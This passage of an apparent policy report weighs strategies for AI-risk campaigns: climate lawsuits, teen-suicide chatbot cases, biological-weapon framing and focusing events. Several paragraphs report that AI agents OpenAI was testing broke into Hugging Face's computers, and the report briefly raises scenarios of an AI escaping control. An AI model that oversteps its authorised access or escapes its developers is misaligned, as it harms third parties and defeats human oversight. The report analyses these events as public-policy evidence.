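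The judges had a practical reason for ruling in favour of the organisation but not the named victims. Climate change affects everyone, and if everyone it affects counted as a victim, anyone could sue any government over its climate policy. The women were still useful to the campaign because journalists could interview them. On the same day, according to TRT World's *Europe's top court condemns Switzerland in landmark climate ruling*, the Court dismissed a case by six young Portuguese people because they had not gone to their national courts first. It also rejected a claim by a former French mayor who feared that the sea would flood his town.

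The victory has changed Swiss policy very little so far. The Court let Switzerland choose its own measures and ordered it to pay €80,000 in costs, which it did. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* records that the government said in August 2024 that it already met the judgment's requirements. The laws it cited had been passed, or at least begun, before the ruling. In 2025 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which supervises such judgments, invited Switzerland to consider an independent climate council. *Death by a Thousand Cuts* (Boillet and Blattner, 2026) reports that the government refused on 30 September 2026. A few weeks later, the women won a Council of Europe prize for democratic innovation (Ziegler, 2026, *Elderly Swiss women win European prize for landmark climate case*). Blick's *Bekommt die Schweiz Klima-Kontrolleure?*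 reports that Swiss officials attributed 326 deaths to heat in 2024 alone, and observes that the ruling's effects are now barely visible.

An AI campaign could use an association as its plaintiff, but the association would need members who had already been hurt or were clearly about to be. It could more easily do what the Swiss women did and hold a government to its own promises. The Court found that Switzerland had missed an earlier target and had never set a proper limit on its total emissions. People who want limits on AI could first ask governments for modest commitments that outsiders can check, and go to court when a government breaks them. Most governments have so far promised too little about catastrophic AI risk for anyone to show that they have broken a promise.

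### An opinion from The Hague

The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, considered the duties of all states rather than one. Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion* reports that law students at the University of the South Pacific started the campaign to put the question to the Court, and that more than 130 states supported them. The UN General Assembly requested the opinion in March 2023, and the Court answered unanimously in July 2025.

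The judges said that states have a duty to prevent significant damage to the environment and to cooperate in good faith. Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark Advisory Opinion on States’ legal obligations* notes that this includes regulating private companies. Some high-emitting countries had argued that the climate treaties alone defined their duties, but the judges disagreed and applied other international law as well, according to IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025). Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere (2025) reported in *ICJ* that the judges also concluded that countries and people harmed by climate change might be entitled to reparations.

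The opinion isn't binding, although national judges are likely to take it seriously. The Court had modest expectations. In a closing passage quoted in A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis*, the judges wrote that a lasting solution would take "human will and wisdom" and a change in how people live.

Asking the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion is one of the easier tactics to copy, because no country can veto a request from the General Assembly. A coalition of small states could seek an opinion on what duties countries have to prevent their companies from building AI systems that endanger everyone else. But the judges in the climate case had a body of treaties to interpret and a scientific consensus that no major government disputed in court. On AI, they would have few treaties and experts who disagree, so their answer could easily be too vague to help. The climate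 opinion also took more than two years, which is a long time in AI development.

### Ninety producers

Climate campaigners needed specific parties to accuse, rather than everybody. In 2014 the researcher Richard Heede gave them a list of 90 coal, oil, gas and cement producers. He calculated their emissions from production records, after subtracting the part that nobody burned, such as oil used in plastics. Together, the 90 producers accounted for about 63% of the industrial carbon dioxide and methane that people had released since 1751.

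The list let people put a number on one company's responsibility. In 2015 Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German energy company RWE because a melting glacier threatened to flood his town. He asked RWE to pay 0.47% of the cost of protecting the town, which was Heede's estimate of the company's share of global emissions. A German court rejected his claim in May 2025, after experts had estimated about a 1% chance of a flood reaching his house within thirty years. But the judges accepted that a large emitter could be liable in principle.

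Producers can reply that they sold a legal product and that their customers burned it. Forty of the ninety were state companies or state-run industries, which are harder to sue or shame than Exxon. The list is therefore more useful for arguing about who should pay than for stopping anyone from drilling.

An AI campaign already has a short list of companies. It could try to measure each one's responsibility in a similar way, for example by its share of the computing power used to train advanced models, but that share would be a weaker measure. A company with 1% of emissions can be said to have caused about 1% of the warming, because each ton adds to the total. Risk from AI isn't proportional to computing power in this way, since a company with 1% of it might build the one system that escapes, while a company with 30% never does. A court that found a 1% chance of flooding too small, even though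 hydrologists could calculate it, would also be unlikely to award damages for a risk on which experts' estimates differ by more than a factor of a hundred.

### Islands as witnesses

Some low-lying island countries may become uninhabitable as the sea rises, although they have contributed almost nothing to the warming. They make very good moral witnesses because they can't fairly be called hypocrites and they have seats at the United Nations. In 2021 Tuvalu's foreign minister, Simon Kofe, showed the cause, the victim and the harm in a single picture. He recorded a speech to the UN climate conference while standing in the sea in a suit and tie, at a spot that had once been dry land.

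Island states have also got results in negotiations. They pressed for years for a limit of 1.5°C, and the 2015 Paris Agreement included it as a goal alongside the weaker one of staying well below 2°C. Vanuatu led the diplomacy behind the request to the International Court of Justice, which included specific questions about duties towards small island states and future generations, according to HSF Kramer. It is less clear that island states have changed what large emitters do, because countries adopted the 1.5°C goal but then failed to cut emissions fast enough to meet it.

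Many countries could say that they have no advanced AI companies and would suffer from a catastrophe that a foreign company caused. Their governments could initiate resolutions and requests at the UN, as Vanuatu did. But an escaped system or an engineered pandemic would threaten Kenya and California alike, so no government can speak, as Tuvalu's can, for the country that will disappear first. Kofe's speech also worked because he could stand in water that was already there, and advocates have no similar way to show an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened.

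### Did better messages cut emissions?

Skeptics of these efforts can point to emissions. Climate advocates have had more time, money and research than AI campaigners are likely to get, and they have largely persuaded people to believe in climate change. Yet ClientEarth noted in a submission to the European Court of Human Rights that global emissions were still not falling, let alone at the necessary rate. If messages were enough, emissions would have fallen by now, given that average belief in climate change is 86 out of 100. Vlasceanu and colleagues also doubt that persuading individuals can do enough on a global scale, and suggest that governments may need to give priority to regulation and investment.

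Defenders of the messages have two reasonable replies. First, nobody knows how high emissions would be if there had never been a climate movement, so the missing baseline also makes it hard to show that the campaigners failed. Without public concern, Germany would probably not have subsidised solar panels so heavily in the 2000s, and those subsidies helped make the panels cheap everywhere. Second, the messages were supposed to win public support for laws, not to replace them. Vlasceanu and colleagues cite research in which public support was the best predictor of whether governments adopt a climate policy.

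The replies defend the early messages better than the later ones. Once most people agree, raising belief by another two points will not close a coal mine, and advocates' time is better spent on courts, subsidies and elections. AI campaigners may reach that stage sooner than they expect, since large majorities already tell pollsters that they want stronger laws. They will also have less to offer voters than climate campaigners, who eventually had a substitute for coal in solar panels, which produce the same electricity. A government that forbids superintelligence has to persuade people to give up whatever benefits it might have brought, and can offer only the narrower systems they already have.

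## Starting from people already harmed by AI

Campaigners against catastrophic AI risks have no victims to point to, but other people, including parents whose children died, say AI has already harmed them. One strategy is to campaign on these harms first and later use the resulting rules against larger dangers. Its success depends on whether a rule written to protect a child from a chatbot would also restrain a company about to build an AI system it can't control.

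### Two deaths and two lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters, and had formed a romantic attachment to one. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. Google had rehired the founders as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal, according to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*.

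Garcia alleged that Character.AI had no proper safeguards against such a relationship and responded inadequately when her son wrote about harming himself (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). In September 2025, she told Congress that the platform had no way of alerting an adult (CBS News, *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide linked to Character.AI*).

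Character.AI introduced safety features for teenagers in December 2024, and the following autumn it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death. Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

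Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian, began using OpenAI's ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. They allege that Adam confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and that it gave him information about methods. They also say OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material and could have used it to cut off these conversations (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

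OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. In its court filing, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had misused ChatGPT, because its terms prohibit users from asking for advice about suicide. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*).

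In February 2026 a judge grouped the Raines' case with eleven others, which OpenAI wanted and the Raines did not (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The cases were still at an early stage in August, when another judge appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

These cases meet Keck and Sikkink's conditions far better than loss of control does. The victim is a named child, a company made the product, and the alleged causal chain is short: a boy confides in a chatbot, its replies make him more likely to kill himself, and he dies. People also remember the cases. Participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups repeatedly mentioned Sewell and Adam as examples of the worst that could happen.

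The third link is the disputed one. Suicide usually has several causes, and OpenAI's defence attributes Adam's death to his already being unwell and breaking the rules. The Raines' main legal theory, strict product liability, avoids part of this dispute. As *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes, this theory can treat a product as defective because it is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. The parents then don't have to prove that OpenAI was careless, but they still have to prove that the defect contributed to Adam's death.

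In October 2026, while defending suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT can't be considered a product (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If judges agree, product liability will be of little use against AI companies for harms of any size.

### Data centres and jobs

Few people protest about the risk of extinction from AI. PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning on it, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026. By one count, more than 800 local groups in 49 American states are organising against data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI companies need. A petition with over 1,800 signatures stopped a project in one small Pennsylvania town. Signing a petition takes less effort than travelling to a march, so that number isn't directly comparable with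 the turnout in London. But so many people have come to meetings about data centres that some towns have had to move them outdoors.

Data centres are easy to campaign against, even though few people claim that one has injured them. When a company applies to build one, residents expect higher electricity bills, less water and a constant hum. The council can refuse permission, so residents know whom to lobby and when they have won.

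Opposition to data centres could slow AI development, because companies need enormous computing power to train their most capable models. Opponents stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. But most residents would be satisfied if a company paid for its own power or built in the next county, and neither concession would change which models it trains.

Job losses worry more people. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. But responsibility is harder to assign, because an employer who blames AI for redundancies may be responding to poor sales. The usual remedies, such as retraining and severance pay, also take effect after a company has built and sold the system. One proposal goes further, using labour unrest as the basis for a ban.

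### How a rule for children might spread

Trippenbach and colleagues expect rules won over jobs and children to spill over into protection against catastrophe in four steps:

1. People become more concerned about AI because of harms they can picture.
2. Parents, workers and other groups press politicians at the same time, each for their own reasons.
3. Governments respond with general measures: safety testing before release, independent audits, liability for harm, and transparency rules with protection for whistleblowers.
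4. Officials later use the same measures and institutions against catastrophic risks.

They compare this to environmental policy, which grew out of separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy, but they call the comparison a heuristic rather than a prediction. They also warn that a campaign could stall at age restrictions, or that industry could dismiss it as a moral panic.

The fourth step is plausible because institutions are easier to expand than to create. Suppose a regulator can delay the release of a chatbot that encourages self-harm. It would already have inspectors, legal authority and some experience arguing with AI companies. Legislators could then amend the law to add a test of whether a chatbot helps people make biological weapons, without setting up a new agency.

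Britain's Online Safety Act is an encouraging precedent. Molly Russell, a British teenager, died after Instagram had shown her harmful material, and her father campaigned for years to make platforms responsible for what they recommend. The Act that followed in 2023 covers much more than self-harm, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. But it has mostly grown to cover other ways online services can hurt people, which is different from the risk that a model escapes from its developer during testing, before it has any users.

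### Reading Adam's Law

California is a better test, because legislators there have responded directly to the deaths. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that requires chatbots to remind users that they are not human. Hours later he vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from offering chatbots to under-18s unless they could ensure that the chatbots wouldn't encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations (Education Week, *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media*, 2026). The vetoed bill was closer to what campaigners against catastrophic AI risks want, because it would have required companies to show that their chatbots were safe before offering them to minors.

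On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed a stronger law on companion chatbots. Lawmakers named it Adam's Law, and Maria Raine brought a photograph of her son to the news conference (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*, 2026). The table lists the law's main duties, as described in National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* and Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. The right-hand column gives a judgment on whether each duty would help control a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) before its release.

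| What a company must do | Would it help with a frontier model before release? |
|---|---|
| Determine users' ages, or give everyone the protections meant for children | No |
| Assess the risks to children, and document how it will reduce them, before offering a new or substantially modified chatbot | Partly: the duty applies before release, but only to children's safety |
| Follow a crisis protocol for suicide and self-harm | No |
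| Build in usage reminders and other protective features | No |
| Turn off memory and notifications for children by default, and limit them to one hour at a time and two hours a day | No |
| Let parents change these settings, or block access for children under 16 | No |
| Remind children during long conversations that they are talking to an AI system | No |
| Undergo independent child safety audits and repeat the risk assessment every year | Partly: outsiders examine the company, but for dangers to children |
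| Face civil liability for breaking the rules | Partly: it deters violations, but only of these rules |

None of the duties would require a company to find out whether it could control a model. The risk assessment comes closest, because a company that put a new frontier model into its chatbot would probably have to assess it before Californians could use it. The company would do that assessment itself, though, and could approve a model that was safe for children but very good at breaking into computers.

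The law also covers only people who make a companion chatbot available to users in California, which it defines as a chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It would not have applied to the experimental agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, because they were not companions and OpenAI had not offered them to the public.

Liability is also less useful against catastrophe than Trippenbach and colleagues suggest. It works by making a company pay for harm, and no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions. Character.AI went bankrupt after far smaller claims, though it also blamed other difficulties.

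The rules expanded quickly, which is some evidence of spillover. Within a year, California went from requiring reminders to requiring risk assessments and independent audits. On the day he signed the stricter rules, Newsom also signed a four-year ban on toys containing chatbots. Legislators were willing to halt an AI product before most families had bought one, although toy makers have much less to lose from a halt than OpenAI does.

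The day before, Newsom had signed separate laws on the oversight of AI companies, including one that requires the state to write rules for independent evaluators. Anthropic supported these laws, which are closer to what campaigners on catastrophic risk want. Anger about chatbots may have helped them pass, or the summer's incidents may have been enough on their own.

### From children to rogue agents

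State attorneys general provide better evidence that concern about AI's effects on children can lead to concern about loss of control. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, had already joined officials from more than forty states and territories in a letter about AI and children (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children*) when, in August 2026, she led fifteen states in demanding answers from OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026).

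On 14 October, Iowa and seven other states sued OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main accusation is that the company claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. But the states also complain about rogue agents, hurried safety testing and an unfulfilled pledge to give more computing power to safety research. Iowa included a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. If Iowa won on that count, a child-safety lawsuit would have helped to set a standard for testing systems before release.

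The attack on Hugging Face gave the states a reason to act regardless of the child cases, so their action doesn't prove spillover. Those cases probably helped, because they had given officials a reason to distrust OpenAI and a legal argument about misleading safety claims that also applies to rogue agents. But the courts haven't ruled on these accusations.

### The proposed pledge

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has taken child safety to the international level, where a norm would have to form. He called for an AI Child Safety Pledge in Geneva on 6 July 2026, at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to Geo News (2026), companies would have to prove that any system children can use is safe, show zero tolerance for sexual abuse, and connect children in distress to real human support. He compared AI with medicines and toys, which companies must test before children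 get them.

The demand for proof is the most useful part for campaigners on catastrophic risks. Children can use most general-purpose chatbots, so a strict reading of the demand would require companies to prove that some of the world's most capable models are safe before releasing them. But a company could avoid that duty by excluding children, or interpret "safe" to mean only safe for the child. Guterres also asked only for a pledge on this, whereas in the same speech he wanted international law to ban autonomous weapons.

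Some families already make a demand similar to that of the Statement on Superintelligence, which opposes developing superintelligence until there is good evidence that it is safe. Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His parents are suing OpenAI in San Francisco and want to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until someone has independently verified its safety (LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026)).

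### Age checks, families and allies

Adam's Law supports the objection that child-safety campaigns will end in age checks. OpenAI endorsed the law and promoted ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections, according to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*. OpenAI presumably finds the law's requirements acceptable. Defenders of the strategy can reply that the law also requires audits, which legislators can widen later. These defenders will have to ask for wider audits explicitly, since few parents will demand tests for cyberattacks on their own.

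Another objection is that campaigners would be using grieving families for a different cause. Families already suffer for going public. OpenAI, for example, told the court what it called "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health and life. Campaigners also benefit if people overestimate how common such deaths are, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when a vivid case comes easily to mind.

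Families can decide for themselves to support wider rules. Maria Raine has publicly asked other states to pass laws like California's, and several families have sued OpenAI, accusing it of releasing ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing. A campaign exploits families if it hides its main concern until after the press conference, but it can work with them fairly by telling them its full aims and supporting their demands, even when these do nothing about catastrophe.

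A broad coalition may also split. Some readers of the newsletter Transformer objected to an article that recommended one. One commenter feared that AI safety would become a left-wing cause and lose any influence over a right-wing government. Another argued that unemployment is a separate problem from safety, and that putting the most affected groups first makes little sense when extinction would affect everyone.

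Child safety is less vulnerable to the first of these complaints, since most of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans. The disagreement over aims is harder to resolve. A parent may be satisfied with a safer chatbot for teenagers, and a town may be satisfied if the data centre is built somewhere else, but people who fear extinction want OpenAI to stop building more powerful models. The company could satisfy the parent and the town and still build those models. Independent testing before release is a better shared demand, because parents could support it to protect their children and it could also cover loss of control. The coalition would have to put tests for both risks into the first bill, while the parents were still angry.

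## Using pandemics and biological weapons as the concrete case

Campaigners who have one minute to explain how AI could kill millions of people often describe an engineered pandemic, in which someone with no training in biology makes a dangerous virus with help from an AI system and releases it. As far as anyone knows, this has never happened, so campaigners have no real victims to point to. But most listeners have lived through a pandemic and can imagine a worse one.

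### An easier story to tell

COVID-19 killed millions of people and shut schools, shops and borders. In Elsey and Moss's survey, far more British adults named pandemics than AI as a likely cause of human extinction, so a campaigner who connects AI to pandemics can use a fear people already have. But the memory of COVID-19 can also hurt a campaign, because people still argue about where the virus came from and whether the lockdowns were worth it, and some no longer trust experts who warn them about disease.

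An engineered pandemic also suits a campaign because the harm is bodily and the attacker means to kill, so nobody will call it an accident. The causal chain is shorter than for loss of control, and AI's help is the only unfamiliar link. Listeners don't have to believe that software could pursue goals of its own.

Biological attacks are also already illegal. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and requires them to stop anyone on their territory from doing so. The UAE Mission to the UN told the Security Council that the consensus against weapons of mass destruction rests on treaties such as this one. So a campaigner can take it as agreed that biological attacks are wrong, and only has to argue that AI developers share the duty to prevent them.

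Despite these advantages, the message isn't very popular. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored only modestly in Trippenbach and colleagues' study, and the researchers suspect that worries about global security at the time raised even that score. The theme did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so it may be more useful for reaching conservatives than for starting a mass movement.

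### From open letters to the Security Council

The 2023 extinction statement used pandemics only as a comparison, to show how seriously governments should take AI. Later appeals treated pandemics as one of the dangers of AI. In CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, an interview about the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the data scientist Gabriel Wang listed engineered pandemics first among the risks. One of the campaign's example prohibitions would stop companies from releasing systems that can help people make weapons of mass destruction.

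In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter about biological weapons (Foundation for American Innovation, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). They asked American legislators to make companies that sell synthetic DNA check what customers order and who they are, and keep records. Many sellers already do this voluntarily. According to Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design*, a bill from the Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar would require it, with exemptions for clearly harmless material.

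The letter attracted people who seldom agree about AI. Meta's chief AI officer signed it, although no Meta leader had signed the extinction statement. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, and executives of companies that make synthetic DNA also signed. Another signatory, quoted in Berkman Klein's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), called the group "unusual bedfellows". Christine Wormuth signed because she thought screening was a practical solution. She heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a large, established security organisation and the kind of gatekeeper that campaigns against weapons have needed.

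But the signatories asked nothing of AI companies. They wrote that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", which is probably why so many people could sign.

*Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei asked the Council in September for a ban on AI-made biological weapons. This was a clever choice for a first agreement, because a government would be embarrassed to argue against it. The United States still opposed new international controls.

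The American position is less consistent than it looks. A year earlier, President Trump had promised the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (Foreign Policy Blogs' *At the U.N., Trump Proclaims Strong Will to Lead Global Fight* (2025)). The convention has no inspectors, so a working system would be a major change. *A very thin gruel indeed*, a post on the chemical and biological disarmament blog The Trench, criticized the proposal for lacking detail. Trump also presented AI as the way to enforce the ban, not as the danger. Still, campaigners can remind his government that it said it wanted the convention enforced.

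### Can AI help an amateur?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the best experiment on the subject, found that AI models helped novices much less than the campaign story suggests. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory. Over 39 four-hour sessions, they attempted tasks that resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, without being taught how and using a virus not known to cause disease. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no chatbots. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

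Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person doesn't show that AI made people worse at the tasks, and the result is also weak evidence that AI didn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

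The researchers then pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. The pooled results suggested that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users considered the chatbots less helpful at the end than near the beginning.

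The trial could overstate or understate the risk. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, but participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and companies have since released much more capable ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Two of the trial's funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on its advisory board but no authority over the design. The leading AI companies founded the Forum, and Sentinel Bio's founders signed the June letter, so a suspicious reader could imagine a bias towards either answer.

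The trial is a reason to be careful with evidence from written tests. The June letter says that AI systems now beat virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in their own fields. In April 2026 the New York Times reported that experts testing public models had obtained detailed information about biological weapons, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Google alertam EUA sobre risco de armas biológicas* (2026). Both reports are worrying, but the models in the trial had also done well on written tests, and most people who used them still couldn't do the work.

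### What the companies report

AI companies set thresholds for dangerous abilities and promise stronger precautions for models that cross them. They publish their findings about a model's abilities and risks in a system card. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already had plenty of resources, but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

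Anthropic was less reassuring in a report on misuse that September. According to The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026), the company said its 2025 models had been "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a skilled user do dangerous biological research, but that it could no longer say this with confidence about its current models. This doesn't mean Anthropic found that the current models can provide such help. Outsiders also have to take much of this on trust, because the company that sells the models did the assessment.

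The system card and the misuse report are mainly about skilled teams, whereas Hong and colleagues tested beginners, so their findings can all be right. A model may greatly help someone who has kept cells alive for years but be little use to someone who can't. This is awkward for campaigners because they usually warn about beginners, where the evidence against their claims is strongest.

The real cases don't have an obvious villain either. Anthropic's September report describes five in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In one, the company blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, better at spreading and evading immunity (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). The same knowledge can help scientists develop a vaccine. Jacob Klein, who leads this work at Anthropic,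 said nobody was announcing a plan to kill everybody "in a comic book kind of way", according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026). But Google had reported a more blatant case two days before Anthropic's report, in which someone asked its model for a complete guide to making weaponised biological agents.

### Arguing from disputed evidence

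If campaigners say that anyone can now make a plague with a chatbot, opponents can cite a randomised trial in response. People may then also doubt claims that the trial didn't test, just as critics of Sagan's extinction claim cast doubt on the rest of the nuclear winter theory.

Predictions with dates are risky for the same reason. In July 2023 Amodei told Congress that systems expected in two to three years posed a substantial risk of supplying all the missing pieces of a biological attack, which would let many more people attempt one. The trial took place at the start of that period and found that AI gave beginners little help. When the period ended, Anthropic said it could no longer rule out meaningful help for experts. Because Amodei spoke only of a risk, this evidence doesn't prove him wrong, but a sceptic could fairly say it is weaker than his warning led people to expect.

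The June letter is a better model. Its signatories call the evidence about present threats "genuinely mixed" and argue from the trend instead. They also chose a demand that would make sense even if AI gave attackers no help, because people could already order DNA online and find published methods for rebuilding viruses.

A modest effect could still justify precautions. Suppose that one in a thousand groups attempting a biological attack would succeed without AI, and that AI raises this to 1.4 in a thousand. The increase is tiny for any one group, but a single success could kill millions. The total added risk depends on how many groups try, and AI might raise that number too by making an attack look easier.

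Researchers could at least reduce the uncertainty by repeating the trial with 2026 models, more participants and a separate group of trained biologists. The result ought to change some minds. Nobody has a comparable experiment for the risk of losing control of a system much more capable than people. So campaigners have a good reason to demand that outsiders run trials of biological risk before companies release their most capable models.

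### Does misuse crowd out loss of control?

Another objection, which better evidence would not remove, is that the example leads people towards the wrong remedies. If the danger is a bad person with a useful tool, the natural response is to keep the tool away from bad people. AI companies can check who their customers are and block certain questions, and DNA sellers can screen orders. Anthropic has restricted a wide range of biological questions in its newer models. None of these measures stops a company from training a more powerful system, and a company with good filters can cite them as a reason to go ahead.

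The people who might misuse AI are also easy to portray as foreign. The Western Journal, a conservative American site, put foreign "bad actors" in its headline about Anthropic's report and emphasised activity from China. Readers could easily conclude that America should build more AI and keep it from China.

The most serious omission from the pandemic example is loss of control, because checking customers' identities won't help against a system that no longer does what anyone wants. Someone who has learned about AI risk only from this example might reasonably think that trustworthy users are enough to prevent a catastrophe.

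Nobody has tested whether messages about biological weapons reduce concern about loss of control. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no consistent distraction, but they compared existential risks with present harms, not one catastrophe with another. Coverage of the Security Council meeting gives mixed evidence. Stanciuc's headline mentioned only the ban on biological weapons, but her article, like the one in Hürriyet Daily News, reported both dangers.

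Defenders can reasonably reply that remedies for biological misuse could also help with loss of control. Filters work only while the company controls the model, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards. A government that took the biological danger seriously would therefore have to consider forbidding the open release of some models, and perhaps their development, since unreleased models can be stolen. It would also need someone to test models before release, and those testers could look for signs of loss of control too. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes Amodei calling for common global standards for testing models for "loss of control risks and misuse risks".

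Some measures against misuse would also help against an escaped AI system. A system that wanted to kill people with a virus would probably have to order DNA from someone, and a seller who checks orders would have a chance to refuse, whether the buyer was a person or an AI. Such checks are worth having even though they protect against only one of the ways a loss of control might end in disaster.

Campaigners might also give attackers ideas. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that his side had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. A campaign that warns that chatbots make them easy to produce could have the same effect. Campaigners can reply that the idea is now very well known, and that silence would also keep it from voters and legislators. The signatories of the June letter add that attackers may be deterred if they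 know investigators can trace their orders. Campaigners can lower the risk by leaving out methods and by pointing out that most beginners in the trial failed even with AI.

A campaign can address both dangers. The Global Call for AI Red Lines lists help with weapons of mass destruction alongside systems that improve themselves without permission, and calls for people to be able to shut down any system immediately. But a government could agree only to the item on weapons and tell its voters that it had dealt with dangerous AI.

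## Using accidents and near misses

Campaigners who have no catastrophe to point to can try to use smaller accidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Nobody was hurt, but by November the breach had led to a Senate hearing and several lawsuits. Earlier accidents in other industries suggest which events like this lead to lasting rules and which ones people forget.

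### What turns an accident into a law

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws public and official attention to a problem. The American political scientist Thomas Birkland uses the term for events that are rare, that cause harm or hint at worse to come, and that the public and officials learn about at the same time. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most such events changed the dominant issues in their policy area.

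Changing the law is harder. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil along the coast of Alaska, and the public outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation, according to Birkland's *After Disaster*. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, did less to change the law, although part of a reactor melted down.

One difference was that the tanker spill left dead birds and blackened beaches in a famous wilderness, while the Three Mile Island accident did no visible damage and, by all accounts, killed nobody.

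It also helps to have an organised group with a remedy ready. After the Alaskan spill, environmental groups appeared before Congress more often and named particular spills, while oil companies appeared less often and talked about spills in general. In a more extreme case, Congress quickly passed the Patriot Act after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Conservatives had wanted much of the act for years. The government didn't set up a commission to find out what had gone wrong until more than a year after the attacks.

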